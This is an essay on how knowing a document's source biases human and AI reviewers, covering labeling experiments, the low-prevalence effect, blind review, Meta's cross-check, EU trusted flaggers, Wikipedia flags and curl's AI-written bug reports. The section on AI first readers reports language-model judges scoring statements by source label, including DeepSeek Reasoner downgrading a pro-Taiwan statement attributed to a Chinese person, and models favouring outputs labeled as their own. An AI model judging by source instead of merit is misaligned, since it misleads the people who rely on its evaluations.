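*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) describes a mid-2024 experiment that showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it.

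Labels can have larger effects on creative writing. People in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) rated poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written them. Yet people who were told nothing about authorship preferred the AI-written poems and couldn't identify them.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used false labels to separate the effect of a label from the effect of the text. Their passages came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles. They asked 556 people to compare these passages with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. People chose GPT-4's passage as the better match for the style 55% of the time without labels, 48% with correct labels and 62% when the labels were swapped.

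Other experiments have found little or no effect. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story that was labeled human-written, labeled AI-written, or unlabeled. The labels had no reliable effect on how creative or enjoyable people found the story, although people thought the "human" version had taken far longer to write. With about 85 readers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people preferred AI-written relationship advice to human-written advice even when the labels were wrong.

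Software engineers don't always mark down AI-assisted work. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, each with a note giving the author's rank and whether they had used AI. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect, but engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author was listed as junior.

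Some engineers may not have noticed the AI note, which would hide any effect. But Butler and colleagues could rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI, whereas 98% of the participants at Microsoft used AI to write code. Familiarity with AI may therefore matter more than expertise, although none of these experiments gave experts and lay readers the same text.

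In most of these experiments, people judge how good a text is, a question with no agreed answer. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels make people miss actual errors. They asked 505 people how logical each of 32 comments on news stories was. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy.

| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy (out of 5) |
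|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label. Readers who saw no label rated the fallacies about as harshly as those who saw the AI label, so the human labels seem to have made people less careful, rather than the AI label making them more suspicious. People who saw the human labels also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes instead of 28.

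### When AI does the first reading

AI models now do some of the first reading for overloaded reviewers, and source labels can influence them too. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports a test in which four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement once without a source and nine times with different sources.

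When no source was given, average agreement was above 90%. It fell in all four models when the source was given as "a person from China", and it fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. DeepSeek Reasoner scored one statement in favor of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, which has nothing to do with whether the argument is good.

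More recent models also respond to labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored one another's choices. The selections had no writing style that could reveal which model had made them. Those labeled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 out of 7, and those labeled as another model's averaged 4.5. Whether the label was true made almost no difference to the scores.

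Haverals and Martin also gave their style test to 13 AI models. Swapping the labels changed the models' rate of choosing GPT-4's passage by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for people. But the three models that Nahar and colleagues tested rated the fallacies much the same under every label. Labels may affect AI judges less when a question has a checkable answer, but these two experiments can't show this because they used different models as well as different tasks.

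An AI reviewer can also favor prestigious authors. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten published papers under invented author names. It scored the same papers lower when these authors were listed at two little-known universities than when they were listed at Harvard or Stanford. The effects on whether it recommended rejection were smaller and less certain, and the model dates from 2024.

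Source information can reach an AI judge by accident. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) shows that a label in the filename is enough to change a model's scores, and recommends scrambling such information before the model reads anything. Averaging several models' scores removes some of the bias, but not a preference they all share.

### Why reviewers miss rare faults

Most of what a trusted source produces is sound, and this can make its occasional faults harder to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of the targets they were searching for when half the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

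One explanation is that people want stronger evidence before they report something rare. This can be reasonable. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should flag an output if

P(what she sees | faulty) / P(what she sees | sound) > [(1 − b) / b] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where b is the base rate of faults. If both mistakes cost the same, she needs evidence stronger than 1 to 1 when half the outputs are faulty, but stronger than 99 to 1 when 1% are.

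Suppose she gives each output a suspicion score. The scores average 0 for sound outputs and 3 for faulty ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how many faults she would miss if she followed the rule exactly.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Faults missed if both mistakes cost the same |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 51% |

So a reviewer who misses more faults when they are rare isn't necessarily careless. But in safety work, a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm. If it does 99 times as much harm, the rule at a 1% base rate is the same as in the first row, and she should miss only 7% of faults.

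Telling reviewers about the consequences of errors may not be enough to prevent misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that an earlier team tried, including working in pairs and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms.

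These experiments used images, and the effect may be larger or smaller for code and research papers. If the effect is similar, it weakens the random audits described earlier. An overseer who reads ten outputs a day from source A has a 97% chance of noticing within five days that its fault rate has risen from 1% to 10%, assuming she catches every fault she reads. If she misses 30% of them because she has come to expect sound work, the chance falls to 87%. Even if A's fault rate stays at 1%, she will record it as 0.7%, so A will look more reliable than it is.

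Telling a reviewer that an output comes from a trusted source and is "probably fine" could make them miss more faults. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, labelling comments as human-written made people miss fallacies even though half the comments under every label were faulty. Marking only the suspect outputs may have a similar effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which warnings on some items made people trust the unmarked ones more.

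The evidence from professional reviewers is less clear. The Microsoft engineers rated senior authors' code higher but left about as many comments on it as on junior authors' code. The comment counts give no sign that they checked senior authors' code less carefully, although they are only a rough measure of how many faults the engineers found.

### Could the reviewers be right to trust a name?

A reputation is a kind of track record. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* recounts the sociologist Robert Merton's point that a leading scientist's reputation reflects other scientists' judgments of that scientist's past work.

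This could justify even the large effect that Huber and colleagues found. The odds that a reviewer would let the paper go forward were about six and a half times as high with Smith's name as with Inoua's. Suppose a reviewer believed, before reading anything, that 70% of papers by someone like Smith deserve to go forward, compared with 26% of papers by someone like Inoua. Those beliefs may be wrong, but they aren't absurd. The odds they imply differ by about the same factor, and an incomplete check of the paper wouldn't remove that difference.

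Huber and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the author's name made the reviews better or worse, because nobody knows what the right recommendation was. Tomkins and colleagues' analysis doesn't show this either. It uses the anonymous scores as the measure of quality, so even a justified adjustment for reputation would count as bias.

Two other effects of knowing the source are harder to defend. A good reputation is a reason to trust what a reader can't check, but Smith's name also improved reviewers' ratings of the figures and tables, which they could see for themselves. The human labels in Nahar and colleagues' experiment made people overlook faults in the text in front of them.

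Even when a name is good evidence, several people may count it separately. Suppose a famous author's papers have 1.63 times the usual odds of being good. If two reviewers and an editor each adjust for this, and the editor combines their opinions as if they were independent, the name multiplies the odds by 1.63³, or about 4.3. If the reviewers don't know the name, the editor can count it once.

Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that hiding authors' names reduced bias toward prestigious authors only slightly and made reviewers disagree more. The added disagreement isn't necessarily bad, since reviewers who see the same famous name may agree partly because of it, much like the followers of Goldman's guru, who agree because of him.

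### When to hide the source

An overseer can use the source to decide which outputs get read, then hide the source from the reader. In the earlier example, she chose 40 outputs from source B and 10 from source A. A program could make that choice, record where each output came from, remove names and filenames, and shuffle the 50 outputs. Without shuffling, the reader might get all of B's outputs first and guess the source from the order.

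The reader writes down any faults and a verdict before the program reveals the source. After that, she can use the source to decide how far to trust claims she couldn't check, but she shouldn't change her mind about faults she has already found.

Mixing the outputs should also help readers catch rare faults. About 8% of the outputs in the shuffled pile are faulty, compared with 1% of A's. A reader who can't tell which outputs are A's has no reason to relax when she reaches one. Nobody seems to have tested this combination directly, but it would be easy to try by planting known faults in some of the outputs.

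Hiding the source works only if readers can't guess it. People usually can't recognize AI-generated material. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Software detects it much more accurately, so readers would have to agree not to run a detector. Well-known researchers are also hard to disguise. Tomkins and colleagues cite a program that identified who wrote 40–50% of anonymous papers, and 80% when the authors had published at least 100 papers. In Howell and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini named the real authors for six of the ten papers until the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts.

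A rule that hides authors' names should also apply to everyone. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to physics journals that encouraged authors to leave out their names but didn't require it. Prestigious first authors were less likely to leave theirs out. If this continues, reviewers may start to treat a missing name as a sign that the author is not well known.

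Hiding authors' names doesn't seem to discourage reviewers. When the Finnish Medical Journal began hiding them, the share of invitations that led to a review barely changed, from 67% to 66%, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*. But the American Economic Association gave up anonymous submissions in 2011, partly because reviewers couldn't check authors for conflicts of interest. An editor who still knows the names can check for conflicts instead.

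Hiding authors' names won't by itself make reviews reliable. In a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* found that reviewers who saw the authors' names and reviewers who didn't had only 40% of their top-rated papers in common. Part of the difference came from ordinary disagreement between reviewers, which hiding names doesn't remove.

Sometimes a reader needs to know the source from the start. For example, someone reviewing the veterans' stories mentioned earlier has to know who collected them. Knowing that an AI model often makes a particular mistake can also help a reader find it. But the overseer can usually share that knowledge without naming the model, by adding the mistake to a checklist for every output.

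## What does content moderation show about sorting by source?

Social media companies have far more to check than any journal editor, and they have tried sorting posts by what they contain and by who sent them. TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, IT-Online reports. That implies roughly 37 billion uploads in three months. If moderators looked at each one for ten seconds, the work would take about 100 million hours, or 200,000 people working full time for the quarter.

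Automated systems found and removed 178 million, or 97%, of the videos TikTok took down. TikTok put back 8.8 million videos after a further review, which is more than the 6 million it removed without automation. The number of wrongful removals was probably higher, because not every user appeals.

Platforms in the EU generally have to send the European Commission a statement of reasons when they restrict someone's content. In early September 2026, the Commission's public database showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Software alone made 43% of the decisions. But many of the decisions have little to do with social media. For example, Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to the website *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*. On TikTok in the EU, automated systems dealt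 with 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights.

### Which posts people look at first

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software to decide which posts its human reviewers see first. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), reviewers no longer simply take reports in the order they arrive. The software may itself remove a post that it rates as almost certain to break the rules. People review the less certain cases, which Meta says it orders mainly by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

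A simple way to combine the three is to multiply them:

expected harm = chance of a violation × harm per view × further views

This is the overseer's ranking rule from earlier, with the harm of a fault split into severity and reach. Suppose one post is 90% likely to break the rules and will get 1,000 more views, while another is only 20% likely to break them but will get 50,000. If a violation in either post would do the same harm per view, the first post will cause 900 harmful views on average and the second 10,000. The reviewer should start with the second, even though it probably doesn't break the rules.

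The sender's identity isn't one of the three factors, but it affects reach. A footballer with 100 million followers gets more views than an ordinary user who posts the same picture, so his posts should go nearer the front of the queue. Reviewers should also decide on them quickly, because they can only prevent views that haven't happened yet. If half of a post's remaining views come each day, a reviewer who takes one day can prevent half of the post's total views, and one who takes five days can prevent only about 3%.

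### Extra review for famous users

Meta's cross-check program slowed moderation decisions about prominent users. If ordinary moderation found that a post by someone on the cross-check list broke the rules, Meta gave the post extra review before removing it. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) explains that the company built the system to avoid removing acceptable content by mistake.

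In 2021, the Wall Street Journal used documents from former Meta employee Frances Haugen to report that, under the program, Meta had exempted many politicians and celebrities from its usual enforcement. Meta then sought advice from the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its moderation. According to Digital Rights Monitor, Meta said it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day and getting 99% of them right. That still leaves about a million mistakes a day, so a second look at some decisions makes sense.

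In its December 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board objected that posts stayed up during the extra review, which took more than five days on average. Meta was selecting more posts than its reviewers could handle, which created a backlog. One item waited more than seven months, according to The Verge Today's *Meta oversight board cross check program report recommendations* (2022). The backlog also delayed a decision on nude pictures that the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted of a woman who had accused him of rape, an accusation he denied. PBS's *Meta oversight board says VIP moderation system needs major overhaul* adds that a post could go through up to five checks.

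Prominent users have large audiences, which might seem to justify treating their posts differently. Suppose a first reviewer decides that a post breaks the rules, and this decision has a chance q of being right. The post would get V views before the second review. Each view does harm H if the post really breaks the rules, and each lost view costs L if it doesn't. Leaving the post up then costs q × H × V on average, while hiding it costs (1 − q) × L × V. Meta should hide the post during the second review if

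q × H > (1 − q) × L

A large audience makes a careful second review more worthwhile, because either mistake affects more people. It gives no reason to leave the post up in the meantime, because it increases the harm of both mistakes by the same proportion. If first decisions that a post is harmful are right 90% of the time, Meta should leave these posts up only if losing a view of an acceptable post is more than nine times as bad as allowing a view of a harmful one. That could be true of a politician's statement on the eve of an election, but hardly of nude pictures published without the subject's consent.

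The Board recommended that Meta hide or remove seriously harmful posts while the extra review takes place. It also found that Meta had provided no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta therefore couldn't show that the delays made its decisions more accurate. It could have tested this by having a second team judge a random sample of posts from both processes without knowing who had posted them.

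In 2023, Meta accepted most of the recommendations in full or in part, but declined to show publicly which accounts were in the program. It promised a system that would be "more effective, accountable and equitable". Cross-check was still running in April 2024, when Meta renamed the part that depends on a list of users from "Early Response Secondary Review" to "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review".

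### Trusted flaggers in the EU

Under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must give priority to notices of illegal content from organizations with "trusted flagger" status (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). This status only gets a notice reviewed sooner, and platforms must still check whether the content is illegal (Agence Europe, *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*).

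Many platforms already had similar arrangements. Radel-Cormann describes a study for the Commission that found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms that often chose flaggers by reputation. Under the DSA, an organization that wants to be a trusted flagger must apply to a national regulator and show expertise in a particular kind of illegal content. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under DSA* adds that it must be independent of the platforms and work diligently, accurately and objectively. It must also publish an annual report on its notices and what the platforms did about them.

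Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers in late 2025, when the EU had only 46. One organization had spent six or seven months and more than 200 hours of staff time applying for the status. A regulator can suspend or revoke it if a flagger's notices are imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported. By mid-2026 the EU had more than 70 trusted flaggers.

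The annual reports give some idea of how good the notices are. e-Enfance, a French child-protection association, sent 1,946 notices to online platforms in 2025. The table shows what happened to the notices it sent to four of those platforms, according to its *Transparency Report 2025* (2026).

| Platform | Notices | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 83% |
| Instagram | 326 | 56% |
| Snapchat | 227 | 43% |
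| X | 65 | 23% |

TikTok removed over three times as large a share of what e-Enfance flagged as X did, though the association presumably applied much the same standards everywhere. These percentages therefore shouldn't be read as e-Enfance's accuracy. The platforms may receive different kinds of notices, have different rules or be more or less willing to act. A regulator who judged flaggers by their removal rates could punish an accurate flagger because a platform had ignored its notices.

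A flagger's removal rate can also vary with the kind of content. Point de Contact, another French trusted flagger, sent 29,640 notices in 2025, and the platforms removed 97% of what it reported. The rate was 99.88% for child-protection content, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*, but only 64% for intimate images shared without consent, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*. A moderator can often recognize child abuse material from the image alone, whereas judging whether an adult agreed to publish a picture usually requires information that isn't in the picture. A flagger's excellent record on the first kind of content is therefore weak evidence of its reliability on the second, which is a good reason for the law to limit priority to the flagger's area of expertise.

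Point de Contact received 122,317 reports and classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal. If each report concerned one piece of content, it filtered out nearly two-thirds of them before any platform had to review them. This spares platforms much of the review work, but the flagger has to do it instead. e-Enfance says its staff spend 60 to 75 minutes on each report. At that rate, its 1,946 notices took about 1,950 to 2,430 hours, which is more than one person works in a year.

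The DSA provides no money for this, and several of the organizations that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed fit it around other duties. Some platforms also limit how much a flagger can report at once. Meta accepted 20 web addresses at a time, and another accepted ten through a link that expired after an hour. It makes little sense to vet a flagger for months and then apply the same kind of limits that platforms may have good reason to apply to strangers.

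A legal right to priority also doesn't guarantee a quick response. Table.Media's *Trusted Flagger* (2026) reports that the German consumer federation vzbv sent only 60 notices in 2025, and that many platforms answered slowly, rejected them or didn't reply. None of vzbv's three reports to the shopping site AliExpress led to a removal, even though one concerned a children's toy banned in the EU, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*. e-Enfance found that some sites make trusted flaggers use the same form as everyone else and don't ask about their status, so those sites can't easily give their notices priority.

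Priority helps only while few people have it. Platforms in the EU make as many moderation decisions in two minutes as Point de Contact sends notices in a year, so trusted flaggers barely slow down the rest of the queue. That could change as flaggers automate. Some that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed already use AI tools to find content that may be illegal, though people check the results. If the tools let them send a thousand times as many notices, platforms would have to start sorting within the priority queue.

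### A warning flag on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer moderators have long paid attention to whether an editor has an account. This is a useful quick signal because unregistered editors cause more than their share of vandalism. But it can also lead moderators to undo good edits by unregistered editors and overlook bad edits by registered ones. A warning about the edit itself might make moderators rely less on who made it.

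*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) tested this on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine-learning system called ORES gave each edit a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging. The volunteers who labeled edits to train ORES couldn't see who had made them. If the score passed certain cutoffs, moderators using the RCFilters tool saw a colored flag that meant "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging". They could also see whether the editor was registered.

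The cutoffs were arbitrary, which allowed something close to an experiment. If the cutoff is 0.50, an edit that scores 0.501 is almost the same as one that scores 0.499, but only the first gets a flag. If moderators undo the first kind much more often, the flag is the likely reason. TeBlunthuis and colleagues drew a weighted sample from about 17 million edits that scored within 0.03 of a cutoff, and checked whether another person had undone each one within 48 hours.

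| Flag | Editor | Undone just below the cutoff | Undone just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without a flag, moderators undid unregistered editors' work two or three times as often as registered editors' work with similar scores. The flag cut the gap between the two rates from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9 at the lower cutoff, and from 18 to 5.7 at the higher one. It narrowed the gap by making moderators undo edits from both groups more often, with a larger increase for registered editors.

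Some evidence suggests that the extra decisions were sound. When moderators undid an unregistered editor's work just below the "likely damaging" cutoff, a third person reversed their decision 3.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% just above it. The improvement is small, and these rates include only mistakes that a third person noticed and corrected.

The result was the opposite for a second signal, whether a registered editor has a user page. Most committed editors create this kind of profile, so moderators may be more suspicious of registered editors without one. At the "maybe damaging" cutoff, the flag raised the share of undone edits from 5.6% to 18.1% for editors without a user page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one, so the gap grew from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that moderators weren't especially suspicious of editors without a user page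 to begin with, or that a flag may replace some signals about the source while reinforcing others.

The study can't show that registration caused the differences, because registered and unregistered editors may make different kinds of edits that get the same score. Its findings also apply only to edits near the cutoffs. At the highest cutoff, the flag affected unregistered editors slightly more, but bots in some language editions undid edits at that level, so the result may be weak evidence of how human moderators behave.

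ORES itself overestimated how often unregistered editors' work was damaging, so their edits were probably better on average than registered editors' edits with the same score. If so, moderators who treated the two groups equally at each score would still have been too hard on unregistered editors.

The flags also became a quick signal that moderators relied on too heavily. They undid about 6% of all edits just below the "maybe damaging" cutoff and 17% of those just above it, though the edits were nearly identical. TeBlunthuis and colleagues prefer the approach of Huggle, another Wikipedia tool, which sorts edits by how likely they are to be vandalism and encourages moderators to review the most likely cases first.

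### Rules for AI-written posts

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete an AI-written page without the usual week of discussion if it was clear that nobody had checked it. Signs that nobody checked a page include phrases the chatbot addressed to its user and references to works that don't exist. Later that year, the editors adopted a guideline against using AI models to write new articles from scratch.

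The deletion rule depends on one part of a page's provenance, whether a person reviewed it. An editor who used AI and then corrected the result is unlikely to have the page deleted under this rule, and an administrator doesn't need a detector to see that a reference is fake. The rule will miss AI-written pages whose errors are less obvious. The later guideline covers more pages but is harder to enforce, since a good AI-written article may look much like any other.

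The forum LessWrong relies on a detector of AI writing. Its 2025 policy let established users write with AI if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and spent at least a minute on every 50 words, though nobody could check the time spent. The moderators later said they had enforced the rules fairly consistently against newcomers but very inconsistently against established users.

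In 2026 they changed the policy, partly because of TsviBT's argument that AI text isn't testimony. Authors must now put AI-written text in a block labeled with the model's name. A detector checks the text outside these blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, even those by established users. Authors may still use AI for light editing, but not to rewrite several sentences in a row.

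Some writers objected that this treats very different ways of working the same. One well-known researcher dictates a rough draft, has an AI model turn it into prose in his own style and then edits the result. He worried that he would have had to label several of his most popular posts, and that readers would have taken the label as a sign of low effort. The moderators replied that his posts were fine, that the detector wouldn't have flagged them, and that writers who stood behind heavily AI-edited text could ask for an exemption before publishing. This is a little like cross-check, since a person takes a second look before the usual rule applies. Newcomers may be less likely than well-known authors to ask for an exemption.

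Another writer said the same method worked well and two-thirds of a long series was already finished. After rereading the drafts, the writer found them almost useless and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand, blaming the dictation more than the AI. This is only one case, but it supports the moderators' claim that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether they stand behind text an AI wrote for them.

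Other objections were that the rule would hurt honest writers. A newcomer reported that two detectors had rated three of his papers as 55% to 70% likely to be AI-written, although he had used no AI. LessWrong may use a different detector, and error rates differ widely between detectors. Another member argued that honest writers would give up a useful tool while less honest ones kept using it and published more. This objection is stronger against rules that rely on honesty than against automatic checks, but it still applies to AI text that the detector misses.

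At first, the Effective Altruism Forum required authors to disclose at the top of a post if AI had written part of it. According to the EA Forum (2026), this failed in two ways. Some people added disclosures when they had used AI only for research or not at all. Others published low-effort AI text under a note claiming that they had edited it substantially.

Together, these mistakes can make a label almost worthless. Suppose AI mostly wrote 30 of 100 posts. Only ten of those 30 have a disclosure, while 20 of the other 70 have one they don't need. AI then mostly wrote 33% of the posts with a disclosure (10 of 30) and 29% of the posts without one (20 of 70). A reader who skipped every post with a disclosure would avoid hardly any more AI text than one who skipped the same number of posts at random.

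On July 3, 2026, the forum stopped asking for disclosures and began to label posts automatically, using scores from the detector Pangram. A post now gets either no label or one that describes it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators had been using Pangram to decide whether posts needed a disclosure, and they found it "remarkably accurate". They set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing would get no label, and authors can dispute a label they think is wrong. Authors can also see the label while a post is still a draft, which helps honest writers catch mistakes before publishing but also lets others revise a post until the label disappears.

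A wrong label does less harm than a wrong rejection because people can still read the post, so the forum can tolerate more false flags than LessWrong can. But an author may still lose many readers because of a label, since some users said they would probably skip anything with a lot of AI-written text.

One writer objected that the policy labels a post if its author checks every claim and reworks the wording many times with AI, but not if the author restates an AI model's mistaken research in their own words. A reader replied that good research was only half of what mattered to him. He also wanted to know that he was talking to a person, and he found AI writing "samey and boring". The label is useful to him even if it doesn't show whether a post is correct.

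## What happened when software projects filtered AI-written reports and code?

A software project that discards a report of a real security flaw leaves its users open to attack, while a forum reader who skips a good post because of its label does little harm. The maintainers of curl face this risk on a huge scale, because the program runs in up to 30 billion installations, according to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, has published figures throughout the flood of AI-written reports, so outsiders can follow what the maintainers tried.

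### Paying for reports

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid from $500 for reporting a minor security flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the maintainers used to confirm more than 15% of reports as real security flaws, but confirmed fewer than 5% in 2025.

Finding something to report used to take a lot of work. With a chatbot, anyone could ask for a security problem, tell the chatbot to make it sound horrible and send off the answer unchecked. In May 2025, someone reported a flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic, and included a proof of concept and debugger output. The function in the report didn't exist, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said at a conference in early 2026 that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

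By then he could recognize such reports by their style. They were too polite and too long, with perfect English, many bullet points, and titles capitalized like headlines.

The maintainers tried to deal with the people who sent AI-written reports. They added a question about AI use to the submission form, but it relied on the honesty of the people they wanted to catch, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. They also banned reporters who used AI, but a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, though not well enough.

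The curl project ended its bug bounty program on January 31, 2026. In a notice that TechRadar quotes in *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the rewards for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

### Twice as many reports, three times as good

In February the maintainers also moved their security reports from the website HackerOne to GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flood of reports soon stopped, but he wasn't sure why. Perhaps the people sending junk hadn't found the new address. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports and label them as AI junk, so on March 1 the project went back to HackerOne without the bounty.

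The reports came back too, but they were much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), from April, describes the change.

| Period | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | less than half as many as in 2025 | 15–16% |
| 2025 | more than double earlier years | under 5% |
| From March 2026 | about double 2025 | 15–16% |

It's hard to say how much ending the bounty contributed to the improvement, because AI models were getting better at finding flaws at the same time. If people who only wanted the money stopped sending reports, the share of good ones would have risen even with the same models, but the number of reports would not have doubled. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, also told Stenberg they were seeing the trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all ended bounties that winter,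 so better models probably explain most of the improvement. A project that kept paying bounties throughout would be a better test of how much the models contributed.

The rule that an item is worth opening if g × v > c helps show what changed for the maintainers. Suppose a report takes three hours to check. If 5% of reports are real, a maintainer should read one only if finding a vulnerability is worth more than 60 hours of work. At 15%, the threshold drops to 20 hours. A vulnerability in software this widely used is probably worth more than 60 hours, so even in 2025 each report was worth reading when considered on its own.

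The difficulty was finding time to check the reports. If 100 reports arrived in a period of 2025, the team spent 300 hours checking them and found about five vulnerabilities. In a similar period of 2026, the team receives 200 reports, spends 600 hours checking them and finds about 30 vulnerabilities. The team finds three times as many vulnerabilities per hour, but it needs twice as many hours for checking and has six times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

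### A warning sign on every report

Stenberg's list of AI habits was useful when he gave his talk. Suppose that in 2025, 60% of reports looked AI-written, and 2% of those described real vulnerabilities, compared with 10% of the rest. These numbers are made up, but they give an overall rate of about 5%, close to the true one. A maintainer who read the human-looking reports first would have found vulnerabilities five times as fast as one who started with the AI-looking ones.

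By April 2026, almost every report showed signs of AI. By October, all of the hundreds received in recent months did, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). Because real and worthless reports alike now show these signs, the signs don't change the odds that a report is real and can't help anyone decide which to read first.

A maintainer who remembered how bad these reports had been in 2025 would also have misjudged the new ones. In the made-up example, a report had a 2% chance of being real in 2025 and about a 15% chance a year later.

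Many people who object to AI told Stenberg to ignore the "slop" anyway. He replied that the reports were now mostly accurate, though far too wordy, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave curl's users exposed. Attackers can run the same tools. The project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, his blog's archive page. By autumn, every report showed signs of AI, so a rule against such reports would have rejected all of them.

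A rule against AI-assisted reports would have made curl miss good ones even in 2025. According to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports by the time the bounty ended.

Some differences between reports are still useful. Stenberg says that in a good report, a person briefly explains the problem before the AI's long version. Many reports now also include code that triggers the flaw. Writing that code used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work, but now it takes a prompt or two, so including it no longer shows effort. A maintainer can still run the code to see whether curl misbehaves.

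### Sorting by severity instead

In October, about ten new reports arrived each day, and the main maintainers were close to their limit. They could no longer sort reports by whether AI was involved, so they sorted them by how much harm a flaw could do. From October 26, they asked people to post low- and medium-severity flaws on the project's public issue tracker and to report only high and critical ones privately. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) estimates that over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, so the private queue should shrink to less than a tenth of its size.

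Each report still takes as much work as before. Stenberg hopes more people will share the work, since anyone can now comment on a claim or help with a fix. Researchers with AI tools already search each published fix for related mistakes, and he would like them to search before the release.

Attackers can also read the tracker, which gives them slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. Stenberg regrets this but sees no way to avoid it. Someone could also post a serious flaw in public by mistake. He thinks this is unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem, and anyone in doubt can still report privately.

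The maintainers considered dismissing low-severity reports. But if they refuse to register a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal to the CVE program, which runs the public catalog of vulnerabilities, and someone else will register it. So they have adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. AI models often find strange combinations of options that cause trouble in theory but that no real application would use, and the maintainers now tend to treat these as ordinary bugs.

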